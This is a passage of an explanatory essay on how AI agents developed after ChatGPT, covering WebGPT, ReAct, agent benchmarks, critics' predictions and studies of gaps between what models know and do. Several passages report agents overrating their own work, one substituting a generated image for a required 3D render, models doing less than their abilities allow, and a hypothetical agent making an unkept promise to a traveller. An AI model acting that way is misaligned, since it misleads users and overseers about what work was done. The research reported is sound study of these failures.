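where cₜ is everything in the model's input at step t, π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, R is the score for the whole attempt, and b is the average score on that task. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. If an attempt goes better than average, every action in it becomes more probable, even the pointless ones. The useful actions stand out only over many attempts.

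ChatGPT's training also used reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a model trained to predict which replies people preferred. An agent's reward can depend on whether it actually booked a seat, for example, so training can penalise a plan that sounds sensible but doesn't work.

### A browser in 2021

OpenAI had built something close to an agent a year before ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a written summary that included the question and part of the current page, then replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, save a quotation or stop. It couldn't fill in forms, so it couldn't do tasks such as booking a flight.

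The model started each step with a fresh input, and its only record of earlier steps was the summary. The pretrained model could not use the browser because it had not learned the valid commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model.

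People preferred the answers of the best version of WebGPT to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Picking the best of 64 helped more than reinforcement learning did. Judges preferred its answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward measured only the quality of the final answer, and answering questions from web pages is a narrow task, but WebGPT already had tool calls, a loop and a simple memory.

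### One pass through the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) appeared in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT, and gave agents a pattern that many developers later copied. Its name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model alternates between thoughts, which are notes to itself in ordinary language, and actions, which the scaffold runs. In the experiments on factual questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, which returned the first five sentences; look up a phrase on that page; or finish with an answer.

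Suppose the question is whether Beethoven could have crossed Tower Bridge in London. One pass goes like this:

1. The model writes a thought, which is that it needs to know when the bridge opened and when Beethoven died.
2. It writes an action, search[Tower Bridge].
3. The scaffold stops the model there, fetches the start of the Wikipedia page and adds it to the model's input as an observation. The text says that construction lasted from 1886 to 1894.

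On the next pass, the model writes that the bridge was finished in 1894, searches for Beethoven, and gets a passage saying he died in 1827. It then writes that 1827 is earlier than 1894 and finishes with the answer "no". If the first five sentences of the bridge's page had not included the date, the model could have looked up the word "opened" on that page. Neither the question nor either page states that people can't cross a bridge built after they died, so the model has to supply that rule.

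Yao and colleagues describe this as adding language to the set of things the agent can do. If A is the set of actions that affect the outside world and L is the set of all possible thoughts, the agent chooses from A ∪ L. A thought changes nothing outside, and its only effect is on the input for the next step:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

Having an agent write thoughts as well as actions can matter a great deal. In a simulated household, an agent that wrote only actions failed to register that the pepper shaker it was looking for was not in the sink, and kept trying actions that could not work. When it also wrote thoughts, it could first note where a pepper shaker was likely to be, and later which part of the job it had finished.

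The experiments used PaLM, a large Google language model that had no chat training and no extra training for the tasks. With one or two worked examples in its prompt, it beat systems trained on thousands of household tasks by 34 percentage points, and similar systems on a simulated shopping site by 10 points.

The loop was less impressive on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. It got 27.4% right, compared with 29.4% when the model reasoned without looking anything up and 25.7% when it acted without writing out thoughts. In the samples of failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts caused 56% of the failures without lookups and none of those in the loop. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of the failures in the loop, compared with 16% without lookups. Sometimes the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

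A later study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputed the explanation for the household results. It found that the models did well mainly because the worked examples closely resembled the task, and that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the idea that writing thoughts gives a model the ability to plan. It's a weaker objection to the software loop, which any agent needs in some form. Developers have since found a better way than worked examples to teach models to use the loop.

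### From plugins to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first tools in March 2023, when it announced plugins. A plugin let the model send requests to another company's service, such as a flight search. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave AutoGPT a goal, and the model listed subtasks, worked through them using web searches and files, and decided what to do next. AutoGPT became very popular among programmers within weeks, but users found that it often repeated steps without making progress, much as PaLM had.

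The loop was no longer the main obstacle, so developers worked on how the model behaved inside it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, it released Operator, which could click, scroll and type on websites. Deep research, released the next month, searched the web for many minutes and wrote a report. OpenAI said it had trained deep research on tasks that required a browser and other tools, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as for o1.

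In July 2025, OpenAI combined the two products in ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists tools including a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and connections to apps such as Gmail. They ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file in the browser and then edit it with a command. OpenAI called this the first time that users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web, although some plugins could already place orders through connections that companies had built for them. ChatGPT agent could use websites made for people, but it asked permission before doing anything consequential.

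That launch post is now marked as outdated. By mid-2026, commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, as well as the open-source OpenClaw, could browse, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 models in a product called ChatGPT Work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

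### What early agents could finish

Good tests of agents arrived soon after the first wave of them. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, July 2023) provided working copies of four kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum, filled with realistic data. Its 812 tasks included finding out when the user last bought shampoo and deleting all the reviews by a particular scammer. A program checked the result, regardless of the steps the agent had taken, for instance by looking in the shop's database to see whether the reviews were gone.

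The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the models were bad at exploring a site and recovering from their mistakes. GPT-4 could presumably have told a user how to delete a review, so the result was early evidence that adding a loop and some tools to a good chat model was not enough to make a good agent.

Agents have since become much better at short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above the human level on this test. It also cites a study of the original OSWorld in which agents took longer than people to do the same tasks.

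### Two hours at the computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gives agents 108 longer tasks. The typical one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves following a tutorial, using an awkward old web portal, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and bank records. While it is working, an email arrives that changes what it should do. Some employee details appear only in an earlier report, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the simulated user.

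A single pass or fail would be a crude measure of such a long job, so each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The two usual ways of adding up the results can give very different impressions. *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports results on 82 of the tasks, defines them as

Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

where sᵢ is the share of the credit that the agent earned on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks. An agent that does everything on the expense claim except correct the amount might earn most of the partial credit, but it gets nothing on the binary measure. The employee, who wants the right amount back, would probably side with the binary measure.

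In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% when partial credit was counted. If all tasks count equally, it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete ((54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43), so most of its failures were not near misses. GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13% of tasks completed but used less than a fifth as many tokens.

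According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents lost track of stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and finished without checking their work. Difficulty operating the software seldom caused their failures. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. A human assistant with these faults would seem to lack common sense, even if he could explain why receipts should match the claim.

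### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product, editing a video or drawing a floor plan. The typical project took the original freelancer 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They gave no partial credit. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

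When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and ChatGPT agent scored 1.25%, or about three projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, the highest score on Scale Labs' public RLI leaderboard, where Opus 4.8 has 8.3% and GPT-5.5 has 6.3%.

Part of this rise comes from the scaffold. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models ran in the same coding products that developers use, with a full desktop computer, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Because the first agent tended to overrate its own work, a second agent reviewed it as a demanding client would and sent it back until it met the reviewer's standards or the money ran out. The budget also rose from $30 per project at launch to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The scores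 therefore measure the progress of whole systems, and don't show how much of it is due to the models.

Human evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Still, people seem to be much better judges than current models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator for the picture, which an evaluator would notice only by opening the 3D file.

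Even a high score on RLI wouldn't mean that an agent could replace a freelancer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that RLI's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Burnham and two colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, later tried agents on their own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the successors of both, in which none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

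The table keeps the two kinds of score apart.

| Test | Best agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.4% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |
| Epoch's own work, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | – | 65% |

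OSWorld 2.0's tasks are far longer than WebArena's, so the similar percentages don't mean agents have made no progress. Companies tend to advertise the more flattering figure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and that figure was for partial credit.

### Four senses of "milestone"

People who call ChatGPT a milestone on the way to agents may mean that it had a new capability, that its training method was reusable, that developers built agents on it, or that its public release brought in users and money. A fair test of each claim is to ask what would probably have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

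The claim about capability is the weakest. ChatGPT's underlying model came from a series that had finished training months earlier, and developers could already pay to use related models. WebGPT had used a browser in 2021, and PaLM had run the ReAct loop without any chat training. ChatGPT was better at conversation than anything the public had seen, but WebGPT could do more outside the conversation. Without ChatGPT, researchers would have had nearly the same model capabilities in 2023.

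OpenAI had already used ChatGPT's training method for WebGPT, which was trained with human demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Anthropic and DeepMind also published work in 2022 on assistants trained with human feedback, so the method would almost certainly have spread without ChatGPT. Much of the later progress on agents came from rewarding completed tasks, which ChatGPT's training did not do.

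The case for ChatGPT as a base for agents is stronger. ChatGPT agent directly extends it, and chat training made models much easier to build on. PaLM needed worked examples to behave properly in a loop, whereas AutoGPT could just give GPT-4 instructions. But chat models in general are easier to build on, not only ChatGPT. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so the model behind the first popular agents would have existed without ChatGPT.

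ChatGPT clearly mattered as a public event. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. That money matters especially for agents, because training a model on long tasks means paying for a huge number of attempts, most of which may fail.

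ChatGPT may have brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back. One of these companies would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, though perhaps a year or more later and with less of a scramble among its competitors. The most defensible claim is that ChatGPT made capable agents arrive earlier than they otherwise would have, though nobody can say by how much.

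### Why some saw agents coming

The boldest early claim was about GPT-4, not ChatGPT. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. They cited the breadth of its abilities. GPT-4 did well in mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and it could search the web or manage a calendar using tools they described to it.

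"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported that GPT-4 had trouble planning. The model writes one token after another and can't go back, so it struggled with anything that required knowing the end before writing the beginning, such as a poem whose last line reverses the first. It often got short sums wrong when it had to answer at once, and did much better when it wrote out the steps. The paper expressed doubt about how far GPT-4 could go in planning, and noted that it did not learn from experience.

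The remark about sums turned out to be a good guide to later progress. Reasoning models like o1 write out the steps before they answer, and the large gains on planning tasks since GPT-4 came mainly from training them to do this well. Learning from experience has changed less. An agent can keep notes during a task, but its underlying model doesn't change.

In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, because they could handle almost any topic and many kinds of task, including ones nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults.

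ENIAC is a good analogy for generality but a less helpful one for agents, because a general model can attempt all kinds of tasks and still fail at most of them. Three months before Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay appeared, GPT-4 had failed about 86% of the tasks on WebArena. They could reply that ENIAC was unreliable too, and the later history of agents looks like steady improvement on a general design. But their essay gives no reason to expect reliability at any particular time.

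In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he thought chatbots already had far more ability than they could use. He thought they were limited because they had to answer almost immediately, couldn't operate a computer, and, like a clever new employee, knew nothing about the company they were working for. He called removing such limits "unhobbling", and he expected developers to remove all three and produce something like a remote worker by about 2027.

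The first two fixes came quickly, with OpenAI releasing o1 three months later and Operator four months after that. The ARC-AGI-3 results also support him, since the same Astra model did far better when its software preserved its reasoning. But the old model still did badly in the new software, so the missing parts were not the only problem. Agents also still resemble the new employee who knows nothing about the company. On OSWorld 2.0, they did worst when they had to recover facts that were scattered through old records or that changed during the job.

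In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had described a similar sequence to its staff, with five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. It then released products in that order, with o1, a reasoning model, in 2024 and Operator, an agent, in 2025. However, a company can choose the order of its own products, and WebGPT shows that a model could act, in a limited way, before it could chat. The sequence is therefore better read as OpenAI's plan than as evidence that each level had to come before the next. It also doesn't specify how well a system must work to count as an agent.

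### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has always thought that language models are the wrong starting point for agents, and in 2026 he still rejects them as a path to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that an agent should have a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and should plan by comparing those predictions. He thinks text alone doesn't provide enough information to build such a model, and that much of what people and animals know comes from watching and handling things.

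He has also made a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

Language models can often recover from errors. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and correct it, and an agent can see what its actions did. If recovery were impossible, an error rate of 1% per token would leave a 37% chance of a correct output after 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance after 500. The evidence suggests that models do recover, at least on well-defined problems. They now write valid plans of more than 200 steps, which would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated at anything like 1% per token.

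LeCun's worry looks more reasonable on messier work. The agents on OSWorld 2.0 rarely went back to correct their errors, though they could have, and on the longest tasks their full completion rate fell toward zero while their partial credit stayed high. It is unclear whether this is because they lack a world model. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan, which is roughly what a world model is for, though those games were small and fully predictable. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, and an agent could do a lot of useful office work without human-level intelligence.

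At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype agents all year but that the agents would be far from reliable, except perhaps for very narrow purposes. ChatGPT agent came out that July and completed about three of RLI's 240 projects, so he was right about the projects that RLI covers. Fable 5 has since completed about 38, a large improvement, but it still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects.

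Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claimed that models which write and run code are a step towards this. He has a point, because today's agents rely heavily on ordinary software for calculating, searching and checking. But the model controls when that software runs, and it learns to do this from training on text and tasks, not from the explicit knowledge of the world that Marcus thinks is necessary.

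He and Davis also predicted that agents would not work well until there was major progress on common sense, which is harder to judge. Agents have improved a great deal, but models have also become better at everyday questions, so both sides can say they were right. The prediction would be clearly wrong if agents became dependable at open-ended work while still missing the point of simple requests. So far, the failures on OSWorld 2.0 look a lot like failures to understand what a request is for.

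## Knowing the right action and taking it

When an agent on OSWorld 2.0 enters the wrong amount on an expense claim, the score shows that it failed but not why. The agent may have misread the receipts, not known which amount the claim should contain, failed to check a figure it could have checked, or written down the right amount and then entered a different one. The table applies these four causes to the example of the traveller whose flight to Lisbon was cancelled.

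| Cause of the wrong action | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the situation | It thinks a seat is free after someone has taken it | Ask it what the situation is |
| It doesn't know what to do | It knows the seat has gone but not that it can search partner airlines | Ask it for the best next step |
| It doesn't use an ability it has | It could look up the arrival time but doesn't | Test that ability by itself |
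| It acts against its own conclusion | It writes that a flight lands after the wedding, then books it | Compare its reasoning with its action |

How to fix an agent's mistake depends on its cause. Better access to the airline's data helps an agent that lacks information, but not one that has already identified which flight to avoid and books it anyway.

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes it. Two groups described such a gap in 2024 after watching language models play simple games. Even these games were too complicated for them to measure the gap precisely, because it was often unclear what the best move was or whether the model had identified it.

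### Choosing between coloured buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with a much simpler task called a multi-armed bandit. The model is in an imaginary room with buttons of different colours. The reward for pressing a button varies, but each button has a fixed average that the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. If it settles on the first button that gives a high reward, it may never find a better one, but each press it uses to try other buttons may earn it less.

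A standard rule for this problem, called Upper Confidence Bound or UCB, gives every button a score:

UCB = m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the average reward from that button so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. For a button nobody has pressed, n is zero and the score counts as infinite, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

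Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2, an open Google model, to write out this rule, calculate every button's score, and choose according to the scores. They used the 27-billion-parameter version because the smaller ones had trouble with the calculation. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted its written reasoning, or rationale, as correct if its calculation identified the button with the highest true score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They called a press greedy if the model chose the highest-scoring button it had already tried when an untried one had a higher score.

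| | Pressed the greedy choice | Pressed the best-scoring button | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Rationale wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model nearly always identified the best button but pressed it only 22% of the time, a gap of almost 70 percentage points. When its rationale was correct, it made the greedy choice 64% of the time. The paper gives the share of correct rationales as 87% in one place and 89% in another, while the top row of the table adds up to about 90%.

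For example, one of the model's answers came after it had pressed blue four times and green seven times without trying the other buttons.

| Button | Presses | Correct score | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Any other | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

Gemma made mistakes with blue and green but correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. Its explanation was that the untried buttons were a high priority but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

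In this example, the model pressed the button it had named in its conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its own numbers. The mistake therefore came between the calculation and the conclusion, before the model acted. The 64% figure compares only the scores with the presses, so it doesn't separate such cases from ones in which the model names the right button and presses another.

The definition of a greedy press also limits what the experiment can show. Once the model has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of them all and pressing it counts as correct, so all the greedy presses happened while at least one button was untried. A correct rationale then required little more than giving an infinite score to a button with no presses, which is easier than the 89% might suggest. But this makes the failure more surprising, since the model only had to choose a button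 with an infinite score over one with a finite score such as 1.47.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. The final version of the paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), reports similar results when the researchers forcefully told the model to put untried buttons first and explained that an infinite score is always better than a finite one.

Greedy play isn't always bad, however. In a separate test with 20 buttons, where the models chose freely, two versions of Gemma lost less reward over 50 presses than the UCB rule did. The rule spends its first 20 presses trying every button, which leaves only 30 to benefit from what it learns. Schmied and colleagues reasonably attribute the result to the short game. So a greedy press in the main experiment broke the rule the model had been given, but it didn't necessarily reduce the model's reward.

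### What training changed

Without the UCB rule, the models also explored too little. With ten buttons, the largest Gemma tried 6.5 of them on average when it reasoned in writing, and about 2.5 when it didn't. Nearly all of this exploration came in the first ten presses, and doubling the game to 100 presses did not increase it. Schmied and colleagues found similar results in two other families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. With 20 buttons, the best Llama model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model tried 35%.

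When the researchers gave the smallest Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, a history in which one button appeared over and over, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, even if another had given a higher reward. The largest version did this 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, using the rewards from the buttons to adjust their written reasoning and their presses. They deducted 5 points for a reply with no valid choice. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about half of the ten buttons in new games, 12 percentage points more than before. The share of its presses that repeated the most frequent button also fell, from 70% to 35%, when that button had appeared up to ten extra times, but the share remained high after long repetition.

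The paper's claim that this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers measured the gap only in the largest model and report training results only for the smaller two, so there is no comparison of the gap before and after training. The smaller models did explore more after training, and the smallest lost less reward. The results for the middle model, with 9 billion parameters, are unclear. The main text says that training reduced its losses, but an appendix says that the untrained version did better in the main comparison, possibly because exploring loses too much reward in a short game.

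Simpler methods worked at least as well. The largest model came close to the performance of the UCB rule when the software made it try every button once at the start. Giving the smallest model an extra point during training for each new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Training it to imitate games played by the UCB rule made it about as good as the rule. So the models could choose reasonably well between options they had tried, but seldom tried enough options without help. Someone building an agent may find it easier to build exploration into the scaffold than to wait for the model to explore unprompted.

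Training also helped when one move affected the next. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it raised the smallest model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong game-playing program, the score rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model usually drew. Without the list of legal moves it had been given, the model scored only 0.45 against the random opponent, even though the board shows which squares are empty.

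### Measuring whether a model does its best

An agent can also fail without contradicting itself, by doing less than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its available resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it was given. The score is

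G = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result that the model's capabilities would allow if it used them fully. A score of 1 means that it made full use of them, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower out of two of them. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure the blocks with an imprecise ruler. The three possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so a random choice gives 16 cm on average. If the model's skill at measuring would allow an average of 17.8 cm but its towers average 17.0 cm, its score is

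G = (17.0 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) ≈ 0.56

The model achieved a little over half of the improvement it was capable of. Ordinary scoring would compare 17.0 with the perfect 18 and so penalize the model for the 0.2 cm it does not measure well enough to gain. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

The difficult part is finding R_c. Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on measuring alone. The model could measure a block as often as it liked before stating its height, and they recorded how far off it was. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at building the tower with errors of that size. In each attempt, a program added one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and noted the real height of the resulting tower. R_c is the average of those real heights.

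Measuring repeatedly was the main way to do well. A single reading was typically off by about 10% of the block's height, or 1 cm for a 10 cm block. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, and averaging 16 halves it again. The models knew that the readings were imprecise and that they could take more than one.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. The models had to build a tall tower and, in a separate task, divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version of the second task, they only had to name the arrangement. In another, they also had to build it while some of their actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted them. A final version added measuring to all of this.

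Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two equal towers from five blocks, it measured each block once and got readings of 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block in the test was taller than 10 cm, so at least three of the readings were too high, although the model may not have known this limit. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but that it would proceed "for now". The towers it then built were not the best possible.

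Gemini described the better course in its note but took another, so this was more than a lack of effort. "For now" also suggests that it would return to the measurements, but it built the towers from the ones it had. Agents can leave users with the same kind of unkept promise. Suppose the rebooking agent finds no seat and tells the traveller that it will keep looking overnight. If the scaffold stops the loop when the model sends this message, the search ends, and she goes to bed expecting a ticket in the morning. The promise harms her as much as the missing seat does, because without it she might have phoned the airline.

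None of the models clearly made full use of its abilities on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been chance. Models that scored high for goal-directedness on one task also tended to score high on the others, but this ranking differed from the ranking by ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so they scored lower for goal-directedness.

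The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the tower task and told it in another that its answer didn't matter. The first instruction improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring skill should have allowed. This is a little hard to reconcile with its nearly full score overall, unless most of the shortfall came from the larger sets of blocks.

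A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks motivation in any human sense. Developers often train models to finish promptly and answer briefly, and this training may also lead a model to stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, which may compete with other goals from training. The method also assumes that the models understood how to combine the parts of the task. The researchers checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always did, though in the tasks with two towers they needed a reminder that their first idea might not be the best one.

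The results may not apply to reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. A model that invents a reading of 8.3 cm hasn't measured anything, even if it reasons carefully about the number. The test's format may have caused this problem, since later agents routinely wait for their tools to respond.

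### From a picture of the situation to an action

The studies of buttons and blocks judged what a model knew mainly by what it wrote or how well it did on part of the task. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looked inside the model. It analysed 3,194 decisions that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, made while moving through a 9 by 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell.

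For each decision, they estimated what the model believed about its situation (its own position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open) and how much it valued each possible situation. They estimated the beliefs by training probes on the network's internal activity, and inferred the values from the moves the model made. "Belief" and "value" are names for these estimates and don't imply that the model has human-like thoughts.

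The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by not making the best move according to its own estimated belief:

R = max E[g(s′)] − E[g(s′ₐ)]

where g is the value of a situation, s′ is the situation after a possible move, s′ₐ is the situation after the move the model actually made, and E is the average over the positions where the model might be, weighted by how probable each one is according to the probes.

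Suppose the probes put an 80% chance on one position and 20% on another. Moving right is worth 2 from the first position and nothing from the second, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving right is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so a model that moves up loses 0.6 by choosing badly. With perfect information about its position, a model could average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so even a model that moves right loses 0.2 because of its uncertainty.

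Okcu and colleagues compared each normal decision with the move the model made when forced to answer immediately, to see what reasoning changed. They tested the probes on situations not used to train them.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
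| Probe is at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Probe can tell whether the model has the key | 100% | 89.5% |

The gap fell by 43% after reasoning, so the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better, even though the decoded picture of the situation became less precise. The probes read the model's activity once at the end of the prompt and once at the end of the reasoning, just before the move. The drop in precision doesn't mean that the model forgot where it was, because the grid remained in its input and the network could still use it. An earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar change, in which information about the layout gave way to information about the next move.

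The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The estimated values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four directions would get about 25%. If the researchers have misjudged what the model values, its moves will look inconsistent even when they aren't, and this problem was probably worse before reasoning. They also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so some of the apparent improvement could come from a better estimate of the model's values.

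In three cases, the contradiction was visible without any of these estimates. When asked, the model correctly said that there was a wall in one direction, but it had chosen to move that way. Okcu and colleagues asked about the wall separately from the decision, so the model may not have considered it when choosing the move. These three examples don't show how often this happened.

### Information that the model doesn't use

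Information that researchers can decode from a network may play no part in its decisions. Reading a grid leaves many traces in the network's activity, and a probe learns to pick out whichever ones reveal the position, whether or not the rest of the network relies on them. The probe's success therefore shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the action changes too.

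Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's move at the end of its reasoning, where they could predict from its internal activity how decided it was. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal strength. Replacing a small part of the activity with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Even replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens made the model switch to the other decision's move in only 20.8% of cases.

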